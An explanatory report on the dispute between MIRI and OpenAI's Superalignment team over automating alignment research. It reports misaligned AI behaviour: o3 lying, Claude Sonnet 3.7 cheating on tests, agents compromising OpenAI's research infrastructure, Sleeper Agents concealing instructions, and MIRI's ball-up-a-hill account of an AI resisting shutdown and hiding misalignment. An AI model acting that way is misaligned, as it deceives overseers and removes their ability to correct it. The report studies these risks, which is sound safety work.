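# The dispute between MIRI and OpenAI's Superalignment team over using AI to do alignment research

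## The two organisations and the question between them

Alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A call centre manager who wants satisfied callers but pays staff for every call they close will soon find them hanging up early. People who train AI systems face the same gap between what they want and what they reward, and it matters more as the systems become more capable. The hardest case is superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence would outperform people in engineering, persuasion and AI research itself about as much as chess programs already do in chess.

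In 2022, both sides of this dispute accepted that nobody knew how to align an AI system much smarter than humans. They disagreed about whether AI should do the remaining research. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, wanted to build an AI system that would do a large part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that a system able to do that research would already be dangerous.

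The question is whether an AI system can be useful enough to help solve alignment while still being safe enough to use. The answer depends on how capable a system must be to make real headway on aligning superintelligence, and how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe if its developers have aligned it badly. If AI becomes useful for this work well before it becomes dangerous, people can use it for alignment research and survive their mistakes. If it becomes dangerous first, developers must align it correctly before it can help them, which is the problem they wanted help with.

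*Our approach to alignment research* (2022), from Leike's own team at OpenAI, lists as a limitation that the least capable models able to help "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". A year later Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised this objection with Leike in the episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Leike answered that the question was ultimately empirical, because it is very hard to know in which order skills will appear as models grow. He also thought a single scale of ability was misleading, since the language models of 2023 were far better than people at recalling facts but worse at arithmetic. Broad factual knowledge frightened him very little. He wanted to measure how well a model could keep up a coherent lie, or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's control, and to compare that with how much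 it helped in research.

### MIRI

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI, he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to the problem researchers later named alignment. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, morality and AI also led to the creation of LessWrong, the community blog where much of the argument with OpenAI took place.

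Soares, a former software engineer at Google, was the main author of most of the institute's mathematical research agenda, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. He ran MIRI in 2022 and is now its president. Rob Bensinger, whom MIRI's *Team* lists under communications, wrote up the view of OpenAI's plan that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to make public in December 2022.

By then the institute had little research it believed in. It had worked on foundational mathematics from 2013 and had begun a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI reports that over the next two years it looked for better plans, held dialogues with other alignment researchers and wrote up its background views. The write-ups include *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky,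 2022), a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote there that practically all the difficulty lies in building a powerful system that is "less than roughly certain to kill everybody", which is a lower bar than building an AI with perfect values.

When a reader asked in late 2022 what MIRI's plan was, Bensinger replied that it had no organisational plan for solving alignment. MIRI was still supporting several lines of research, but its leaders thought none of them promising enough to back heavily. Yudkowsky and Soares were meanwhile explaining their picture of the problem to others and watching for better ideas. Bensinger was giving his own understanding, with input from colleagues, and not an official statement. MIRI's lack of a rival research programme did not make its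 objection wrong, but it left readers with no alternative to compare with OpenAI's plan.

MIRI has since moved further from technical work. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it changed priorities because its leaders had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about governments.

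According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability. They preferred to find ways to enhance human intelligence first and let the smarter people work on the problem. Like Leike, they doubted that today's researchers would solve it unaided, but they disagreed with him about where the extra intelligence should come from. Others at MIRI had more hope for ordinary alignment research, so "MIRI's position" in this dispute mostly means the position of Yudkowsky and Soares.

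### OpenAI's alignment team

Unlike MIRI, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was building frontier AI models, and its alignment team could test ideas on some of the most capable models in existence. Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, another leading AI laboratory, where he worked on ways to train AI from human judgements. He wrote OpenAI's August 2022 alignment plan with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Its central idea was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research itself. Leike wanted a system that could in time do most of the research, rather than only assist human researchers.

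In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to lead the programme, headed by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. Sutskever had not been an author of the 2022 plan. The new team took in researchers from the earlier alignment team. In this report, "OpenAI's alignment team" means Leike's group of 2022, and "the Superalignment team" means its larger successor of 2023 and 2024. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and has continued the programme there.

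Both sides of the dispute feared AI. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and could arrive within the decade. MIRI's researchers, polled in the autumn of 2023, gave a median of nine years until AGI, so differences in expected dates do little to explain the disagreement.

The two groups differed in what they counted as evidence. Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), valued conceptual insights but thought them "always on shaky ground" without theorems or experiments behind them. His team would try to align the best models available and learn from the failures. MIRI thought that most work in the field, including its own, had made little progress on the core difficulties, because it either addressed other topics or assumed those difficulties away. A good result with today's models could therefore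 be genuine and still be weak evidence about a superintelligence. Leike granted part of this. He described aligning current systems as "easy mode" and wrote that a team that succeeds at it may still fail at the harder problem, but that a team that fails at it should worry a great deal.

### The ideas the argument depends on

OpenAI's main alignment technique in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from a model, and engineers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. The method worked better than Leike had expected. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained this way, to those of an ordinary language model 100 times its size. By OpenAI's figures, the extra training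 took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2 per cent of the computing power used for the original training of GPT-3, InstructGPT's predecessor.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends on people being able to judge a model's output, so it can't reliably correct flaws they don't notice, even serious ones. Leike and his coauthors gave the example of how hard it is for people to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and warned that a model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. This problem would be acute for an automated alignment researcher. Leike told AXRP that such a system might produce as much work as millions of people, and that nobody could look through all of it and give detailed feedback.

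His answer was scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. The version that OpenAI's alignment team favoured in 2022 was recursive reward modelling, in which already trained models help people evaluate the next model. For example, a rater who has not read a novel would need days to check a model's summary of it. If a model first summarises each chapter, the rater can compare the full summary with the chapter summaries in far less time, and can check a chapter summary against the chapter itself. The method is recursive because people judge the small tasks first and then use the results to judge larger ones.

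There was some evidence that AI help with evaluation was useful. OpenAI found that, on one summarisation task, people who read a model's critical comments caught 50 per cent more flaws on average than people without them, even when other people had written the summaries to be plausible but wrong. Leike called this surprisingly strong for a model that was not superhuman, on a task that people did not find hard, though he wondered whether the raters had not been very careful. An AI assistant may also be wrong or dishonest, and OpenAI's plan warned that using one could amplify its subtle biases and inconsistencies. Leike did not expect recursive reward modelling to keep working indefinitely as systems became more capable, but he needed it to work for long enough to supervise a good deal of alignment research.

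MIRI's doubts are about the AI that would do the research, and specifically about consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by modelling their effects and searching for those that reach a goal. Someone who has to get to a wedding when the trains are not running will look up buses, ring a cousin with a car and perhaps set off the night before, without being given these steps. This ability is useful because it finds ways round obstacles that nobody foresaw. In an AI system with the wrong goal, it would be dangerous for the same reason, since the obstacles might include the people trying to correct it. In Leike's account, MIRI and researchers close to it believe that good alignment research requires strong reasoning of this kind. Leike thought it clear that much weaker systems could help with the kind of research his team did, and expected to be able to show this by experiment.

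Another worry is that the same helper could speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, and that systems might become more capable before they become any safer. Leike conceded that most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine-learning research, such as writing code, training models and looking at plots. A system that automated this work would also automate much of capabilities research. He replied that other researchers would automate machine learning anyway, as soon as they could. He also told AXRP that if both fields gained equally from automation, alignment would benefit more because its research community was so much smaller. That claim is open to question, since an equal speed-up leaves the ratio between the two fields unchanged, and whether alignment gains depends on how much work it needs to finish before dangerous systems arrive.

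### Chronology

- March 2022: Leike proposes an "alignment MVP", borrowing the business term "minimal viable product" for an AI just aligned and capable enough to speed up the alignment of more capable AI.
- 5 June 2022: Yudkowsky publishes "AGI Ruin" on LessWrong.
- 24 August 2022: OpenAI publishes its alignment team's plan.
- December 2022: Bensinger, writing for Yudkowsky and Soares, welcomes the publication of OpenAI's plan and disagrees with its approach. Leike publishes his defence of the plan on 5 December.
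- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team, under Sutskever and Leike.
- May 2024: The Superalignment team comes to an end. On 21 May Fortune (2024) reports that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI accompanies with online resources.
- 14 April 2026: Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents an experiment in which copies of Claude look for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.
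- August 2026: Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report a second experiment from Anthropic's programme, on ten known faults such as deception and sycophancy.

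## Leike's 2022 proposal: build an AI that helps align the next one

In March 2022 Leike published a short blog post arguing that alignment researchers could aim for less than a complete solution. They could first build a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, an AI that would help with the rest of the work. His argument has five steps.

1. Humans can solve only a tiny share of all the problems there are. A once-and-for-all solution to alignment may be among those they can solve, but it may not, and people who aim straight for it may be trying for something out of reach.
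2. An AI system could help without being smarter than the best human experts, because it would work much faster than they do and could try many things at once. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million.
3. Alignment research is short of people. Leike's team had more projects it was excited about than researchers to pursue them. If AI can do the work, an organisation can get more of it by buying computing power.
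4. The helper need not be fully aligned. It can do research without acting in the world or using the open internet, and it need not reveal everything it knows about a topic, as long as it sometimes offers something useful.
5. Researchers can use the helper to find better alignment techniques, apply these to a more capable system, and carry on until they reach a full solution, if one exists.

A system no smarter than human experts could help solve problems that humans can't, partly by working faster. It could bring within reach a problem that would take human researchers three centuries. It would also only have to align a system somewhat more capable than itself, and a later, smarter system in the series might find solutions that no human could.

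*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of this kind, based partly on Leike's proposal. Agent 0 and human researchers work on aligning Agent 1, then estimate how likely it is that Agent 1 is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the work on Agent 2. The hope is that each step up in ability is small enough for the current agents to manage. The chain works only if the first agent is not scheming and every later assessment is sound, so small risks add up. If ten assessments each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 60 per cent.

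Leike still cites the shortage of researchers as a reason to automate alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, repeats the point that there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and describes agents that turn "compute into alignment progress". There is some sign that AI can replace some staff. In an informal poll in late 2025, which Leike mentions in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

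According to *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, however, Soares has argued that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if others are easy. If he is right, those parts will limit how quickly the research can be finished, no matter how many copies of the AI helper an organisation runs.

### The August plan and its three pillars

Five months later Leike, Schulman and Wu turned the idea into a programme for OpenAI's alignment team. The plan OpenAI published has three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate, and training them to do alignment research.

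Each pillar supplies something the next one needs. Engineers can use human feedback to train a model on any task that people can judge. One such task is helping with evaluation, so feedback can train assistants that point out errors or find evidence. With these assistants, people can judge harder tasks, including alignment research. Once they can judge that research well enough, their feedback can train a model to do it. The model's research should then yield better ways of training and evaluating its successor.

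As this went on, human researchers would spend less time producing research and more time reviewing the work of AI systems. This division of labour is based on the belief that alignment research is substantially easier to evaluate than to produce, which critics dispute.

The pillars were at very different stages in August 2022. OpenAI already used the first in its products. For the second it had experiments, including a model that browsed the web and supported its answers with quotations and links. On simple questions, people already preferred this model's answers to those written by humans. OpenAI expected harder cases, and gave the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake but that helped it beat a champion. An assistant would have to help people distinguish such a move from a real mistake or an attempt to deceive them.

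OpenAI had nothing to show yet for the third pillar. It thought that later versions of its models could become research assistants, but that the current ones were not capable enough, and it did not know when that would change.

Most of the evidence therefore came from InstructGPT and concerned the first pillar. "Our Approach to Alignment Research" stressed that people preferred InstructGPT to a much larger model and that its extra training had taken little compute.

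Those two claims describe different models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports training InstructGPT in three sizes. The version that beat a model 100 times larger was the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against GPT-3's 175 billion. The computing figure belongs to the largest version, which was the same size as GPT-3. Its extra training took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second.

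Both results are impressive on their own. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 per cent of the time. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. For a company, this kind of alignment was clearly worth paying for.

The results were weaker evidence for the rest of the plan. The feedback came from about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another roughly 73 per cent of the time on tasks that were mostly easy to judge. InstructGPT was also better at following bad instructions. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

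One observation relevant to those problems was that InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French or answer questions about code, although its extra training had contained very little of either. The plan depends on good behaviour carrying over like this, because people will never be able to check an AI that does research on every task. But the team had only a few hand-picked examples and had not measured how reliably this happened.

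### Why the authors expected the helper to be manageable

Leike, Schulman and Wu gave two reasons for thinking that an AI that does alignment research would be easier to align than a superintelligence. One was that it could be "narrower". It would need human-level ability in the fields that alignment research draws on, but could be mediocre at everything else.

The other reason was that language models learn a great deal about human values from the internet. Much alignment research also consists of writing text or code, which they can do without free access to the internet. "Our approach to alignment research" adds that language models "aren't independent agents" out of the box, and so do not pursue goals of their own in the world. An agent here is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, choosing each one based on what the last one achieved. A language model fresh from pretraining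 (the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text) just continues whatever text it receives.

That was a fair description of a pretrained model in 2022, but it applied only to models "out of the box". OpenAI intended to train its models much further, and it named WebGPT, a model that browsed the web, as one basis for research assistants. Developers have since turned language models into agents on purpose, because agents can do more useful work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday by mid-August 2026.

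On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that some of these agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that another group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page. These incidents show that nobody can now assume the helper will only answer questions, though neither proves that a model had lasting goals of its own.

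Leike acknowledged the change in *Alignment is not solved*, writing that it had not been obvious whether alignment would survive the growth of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Some accounts of how AI goes wrong begin with models that become agents, pick up harmful goals and learn to deceive. Several early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning worried him. OpenAI's o3 lied often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests. In 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic.

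Leike became more hopeful when later models did better. His main measure is an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to get the model to misbehave and another judges the result. He calls this method very imperfect, but models improved a lot on it during 2025. A modest amount of extra training data brought one kind of misbehaviour by agents close to zero, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

In 2022 Leike expected the AI helper to be safe partly because it would not be an agent, but by 2026 he was relying on evidence that developers can train agents to behave well. Experiments support the newer argument, but he notes that they involve models whose work people can still read and understand.

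The "narrower" helper has not appeared either. Wen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 for their automated researchers, and Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. Both are general-purpose models. OpenAI is now working towards an automated AI researcher that "can also be" a safety or alignment researcher. Leike expects the automated alignment researcher to emerge from incremental improvements to existing models. The 2022 claim that a narrow system would be enough may still be true, but developers found general ability the easier route to research ability, so they have lost whatever extra safety a narrow system would have given them.

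### The limitations the authors listed

The August plan ends by listing five limitations. The first is that the plan gives too little weight to robustness and interpretability, and that OpenAI was underinvesting in both. Robustness research aims to keep a system behaving well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Interpretability research studies a model's internals to work out what it is computing. This limitation matters because all three pillars train models by judging what they produce, so a model with the wrong aim could pass every check by doing good work whenever people were judging it.

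On the day the plan came out, dkirmani (2022) shared it on LessWrong in *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*. One commenter asked about "inner alignment", the problem of getting a model to really adopt the aim its training rewards. William_S, who worked at OpenAI, replied with a link to a post by Leike on the subject. He added that he was not sure the approach would work in the worst case and hoped for a more robust plan.

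Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he could not speak for OpenAI, suggested another reading, in which the team might not have to solve inner alignment first. It could get research help from fairly narrow systems that were not fully aligned, then use that help to solve the remaining problems. This fits Leike's March post well. It also means that the first helpers might have wrong aims nobody had detected, and the approach works only if they do honest research anyway.

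The August list includes three more limitations, which concern how far the methods would reach. AI assistants might amplify their own subtle flaws when they help with evaluation. AGI might pose very different problems from those of current models, and although Leike and his co-authors expected a fairly continuous transition, a sudden break could make most of the lessons from InstructGPT useless. The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal, which the whole plan was designed to improve. Leike and his co-authors answered that a good training signal would be necessary in any case. That is a reasonable defence, but a team could complete all of the work and still leave the hardest parts of alignment unsolved. The list omits the risk of speeding up capabilities research, which Leike had named as a main downside in March.

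The last limitation listed in "Our approach to alignment research" is the most serious, because it concedes that MIRI's central objection might be right. The post says that aligning a model that can meaningfully speed up alignment research might be no easier than aligning AGI itself.

They drew only one consequence from it: "we won't get much help from our own systems for solving alignment problems". This is mild, because the wording suggests that developers would discover the danger in time and leave the model unused. If they failed to notice, they would put a misaligned system to work on alignment research, and might use its results to train the next one. The proposal included no estimate of how likely this was, no test for it, and no other plan in case it turned out to be true.

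In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith later adopted Leike's term "alignment MVP" but set a higher standard for it. His version safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He reasoned that building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people lose nothing in principle by building it first.

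That is true even if the two tasks are equally hard, a possibility the OpenAI authors had raised. But then people would have to do the difficult part themselves before they had the helper, so the plan is attractive only if the helper is much easier to align. Carlsmith thinks it is, though he accepts that this is open to dispute.

### How much the helper was supposed to do

Leike and his colleagues made claims of three different strengths in these texts, and the claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that AI will assist human researchers. In March 2022 Leike had in mind models that write code, discuss alignment and suggest ideas. People would check whatever they used, so an assistant that was only sometimes helpful would still be useful.

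This has largely come true. Leike reported that by January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. Transcripts are the records of what models do in tests.

A stronger claim is that AI will do most of the work. "Our Approach to Alignment Research", published in August 2022, aimed to "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor required for alignment research", and Leike told AXRP in 2023 that he wanted 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks automated. The last few per cent make a large difference to the speed of research. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes ten times as fast. At 99 per cent it goes a hundred times as fast, and at 99.9 per cent a thousand.

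OpenAI's figures for 2026 fall well short of this. OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once in over half of the cases.

A system that does nearly all the research also has to be far more trustworthy than an assistant. In March 2022 Leike said that the helper need not be fully aligned. That modest requirement made his proposal look achievable, but it doesn't carry over to a system that would replace most of the researchers. In August he and his coauthors wanted models "so aligned" that people could hand over almost everything to them. By 2026 his goal was a model that was as good at alignment research as his own team, and that the team would trust more than themselves to do it well.

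In March, Leike qualified the strongest claim, that AI will find the full solution, with the words "if it exists". The August plan opens with the goal of a system that can help "solve all other alignment problems", but later says that a solution that works at any level of capability is probably very hard to find, and that it aims for something more pragmatic.

In 2026 Leike argued that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, an AI researcher of human ability can too. This is plausible, but it leaves out the possibility he began with in 2022, that human researchers can't solve the problem. In that case, solving it depends on the chain of AI systems in which each aligns a slightly more capable successor.

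Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that the chain fails too, and that no amount of research at the level of top human experts is enough, even with help from the more capable systems that research leads to. People would then have to leave superintelligence unbuilt or find a way to enhance human researchers, the course Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

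## MIRI's argument that a capable enough helper is already dangerous

Carlsmith worried that even an AI that does alignment research safely might not be good enough to finish it. MIRI argues that the first AI in the chain would already be dangerous if it were capable enough to help.

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues made this case in several texts between 2021 and 2025, most of them about AI in general rather than OpenAI's plan. The parts fit together like this:

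1. Solving alignment takes original problem solving over long stretches of work.
2. Work of that kind takes consequentialist reasoning, the search for actions that will reach a goal.
3. An AI system with that ability and the wrong goals could deceive its makers or overpower them.
4. Present training methods do not reliably give an AI system the goals its makers intend.
5. Therefore people must solve alignment before they build an AI system that could solve it for them.

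Yudkowsky chose his points to suit the person he was arguing with and asked readers not to present any one of them as his main argument, so any such list is a reconstruction. Shah (2022) summarised the case along similar lines for a newsletter on alignment research. In his version, the AI has to produce plans that change the world a great deal, and consequentialist reasoning is the simplest way to get such plans. This leaves room for other ways, and Yudkowsky did not rule out a harmless AI researcher in principle, but he expected people to build a dangerous one first.

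MIRI's argument compares two levels of capability. Let U be the lowest level at which an AI system can do alignment research good enough for people to align a superintelligence with its help. Let D be the lowest level at which a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. MIRI holds that U is at least as high as D.

There are two ways to reject this argument. The first is to argue that U is below D, so that a system can do the research while it is still too weak to do much harm. This requires denying that the research takes long-range original thinking, that such thinking has to be consequentialist, or that a system capable of it could defeat its makers. The second is to accept that a system at U would be dangerous if its goals were wrong, but claim that developers can align it well enough to use it. This denies only the premise about training methods, and only for systems at roughly that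 level, so it doesn't require believing that the same methods would work on a superintelligence.

Both thresholds can change. A closely monitored model without internet access has to be more capable to do harm than one with free access to a company's servers, so good security raises D. U depends on how much people ask of the helper, and the dispute is about a helper that does most of the alignment research.

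### Why research ability might bring danger with it

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued about this for several hours in an online chat that Soares moderated. Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he expected AI systems to be doing most of the work by the time alignment became really hard. Research also seemed safer to him than most things a powerful AI might do, because it meant solving intellectual problems rather than achieving things in the world.

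Yudkowsky replied that everything an AI outputs has effects in the world. In his view, the danger depends on how powerful the thinking behind an output has to be and how close its subject is to harmful plans. He gave the analogy of a system trained to drive red cars superbly, which could also drive blue ones because both take the same skill. Developers might train it to refuse blue cars, but it would still know how to drive them. Similarly, he expected a system that was very good at research to have most of what it needed to outwit people, even if nobody had trained it for that.

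His evidence came mainly from human history. Natural selection favoured ancestors who chipped good handaxes and schemed successfully against their rivals, and the resulting abilities also turned out to work on physics, so humans could build nuclear power stations without ever having been selected for it. He also cited GPT-3, which had learned a wider range of skills from a simpler design than even he had predicted in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

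Ngo drew a different lesson from evolution. Human brains came under strong pressure to compete for power and very little to do science, so he thought it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at taking over the world. GPT-3 could do various reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent. Ngo imagined a later system that understood experimental data very well but lost track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it on longer tasks.

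Yudkowsky accepted that limiting an AI's span of attention was a sensible precaution, but he did not trust it. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), could handle passages of about 4,000.

Ngo also thought that a system could have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about its effects on the world, depending on its training. Yudkowsky thought what mattered was whether it had the underlying ability at all. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a hundred million. Someone has to invent the whole technology to make the first dose. If alignment research is like this, a weak helper will make no progress on the hard parts, and any helper that makes progress will already have the general ability that MIRI fears. If the research is more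 like building a house, many weak helpers can each do some of it.

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky said that if a computer-checkable proof of one hard theorem would save the world, he would switch to that line of work at once. An AI might find such a proof by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns and searching very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but it was consistent with his argument. An AI that proves famous theorems and harms nobody is therefore weak evidence against it.

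Yudkowsky had three reasons for thinking that an AI that does science would be more dangerous than one that proves theorems. First, people have to read and judge scientific results, while a computer can check a proof. Second, a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist must model that world. Third, most science involves experiments, and designing one means searching for a set-up whose results will distinguish between two hypotheses, which is already a kind of planning. Yudkowsky granted that an AI would be less dangerous if it only analysed data from experiments it had no part in, but he knew of no way to save the world with such a system.

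An automated alignment researcher of the kind Leike wanted would have all of these features, since much of his team's work was running experiments on models. It would at least work in fairly short steps, and people could stop it between steps.

Yudkowsky gave a rough idea of where he thought the danger began. He thought an AI as smart as a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about an AI at Einstein's level. He normally regards the gap between those levels as very small on the scale of possible minds. If he is right about both points, a modest improvement could take a model across D.

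### Separating the plan from the planner

Ngo next asked whether an AI could make plans without trying to carry them out. Such an AI would receive a description of an imaginary situation and a goal, and write down the steps that would lead from the situation to the goal. It would have to reason about consequences, but it wouldn't be trying to bring any about.

Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that only made plans for imaginary situations would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But if its operators describe the real situation to it, its output is a plan for the real world, and a very small piece of extra code could carry that plan out. Having people carry it out instead would not help much. If an AI designs a dangerous molecule, it makes little difference whether the AI emails the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person copies the sequence into the email.

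Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1 per cent of its time working out how to kill its operators.

This answer is good where people must carry out a complicated plan they cannot understand and get no second chance if it fails. It is less convincing for research, because if an AI proposes a new training method, people can try it on a small model before they rely on it. That only helps if the trial would reveal what is wrong with the method, and the two sides disagree about how well people can judge such work.

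Yudkowsky suspected that simply enlarging models like GPT-3 would not lead to AGI, because they relied on shallow patterns. He thought AGI was more likely to have a setting that could be turned up to make it more powerful, as some game-playing programs get stronger when they search further ahead. OpenAI's plan was based on language models, which may be less dangerous than the systems Yudkowsky had in mind if they reach research ability by combining a vast number of shallow patterns. He considered a similar possibility for an AI that only engineers nanomachines. He called it one of the more plausible miracles that people could name in advance, but he did not expect it to happen.

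*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to AI risk, calls long-range problem solving "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which abandons any plan that its opponent blocks but keeps playing to win. A long project in an unpredictable world needs the same combination of flexible methods and a fixed aim. People often remark that ChatGPT doesn't seem to pursue goals and that it is bad at long projects. MIRI thinks these observations are connected, and notes that OpenAI's o1, which planned further ahead than earlier models, was also more tenacious.

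That connection is plausible, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the tenacity is. An AI system can work stubbornly at a task and have no aim that outlasts it. To conclude that such systems would lead to a takeover, MIRI also needs the claim that training gives them wrong goals, and that these goals extend well beyond their assigned work.

### Why its makers could not rely on its goals

MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. Anyone who might switch it off or change its goal is an obstacle, since an AI with a different goal would no longer move the ball. This would be true even if the AI had no fear of death or dislike of people. It also explains why a misaligned helper might hide its misalignment. Its developers would retrain it if they found out, so behaving well would serve its goal best until it no longer needed their approval.

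MIRI thinks a model is likely to end up with the wrong goals because developers don't write its goals into it. They reward behaviour, and training produces whatever internal machinery leads to that behaviour. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to nutritious food until people invented junk food. Training might likewise produce an AI whose goals match the intended ones only in the situations it trained on. This is the inner alignment problem that a commenter raised about OpenAI's plan.

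MIRI also cites *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic experiment from January 2024 in which researchers gave a model secret instructions. The model kept them hidden during evaluations and reasoned, though poorly, about when to lie. The experiment is good evidence that a model can conceal an aim, but not that ordinary training will give it an aim it has reason to conceal.

*AGI Ruin* argues that developers will not be able to find and correct wrong goals over many attempts. They can test a weak system safely, but the first system above D has to be aligned when they first run it, since a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try. The alignment that developers achieved in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous conditions they could never train on, because that training would require letting a dangerous AI misbehave and then penalizing it.

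Some problems may also appear too late for anyone to study them in safe systems. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. He guessed that this is about the middle problem in order of appearance, so about half of the problems of superintelligence will appear only after it. Researchers can try to produce the later problems early in the laboratory. He agreed this would help if they predict the right problems and find solutions that still work on stronger systems.

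Soares named this worry the "sharp left turn" in his 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point spread quickly to many new fields, but that the alignment it learned in training will not. He again compares AI to humans, whose brains changed little while their culture produced science and technology. They used these to invent birth control, which works against the reproduction that natural selection favored. An AI might likewise gain much of its ability from what it works out for itself, and its alignment training would not affect those gains.

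This makes almost any goal hard to instil, including a simple one. In July 2022 Soares wrote that it would be an enormous advance if people could build an AI that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its builders would have learned how to make a very capable system keep pursuing a goal they had chosen, even though nobody wants that particular goal. An AI doing alignment research would need to be honest, and honesty is harder to instil than the diamond goal because it depends on what people believe and on what counts as misleading them.

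In the same post, Soares checked whether several other researchers' plans dealt with this problem. He did not discuss Leike's, but his reply to the engineer Eric Drexler also applies to the "narrower" alignment researcher in OpenAI's August plan. Drexler wanted to divide AI into separate services, each too narrow to be dangerous, and have people combine their work. Soares expected that either the services would have too little general intelligence to serve this purpose, or one of them would have enough to raise the whole alignment problem again.

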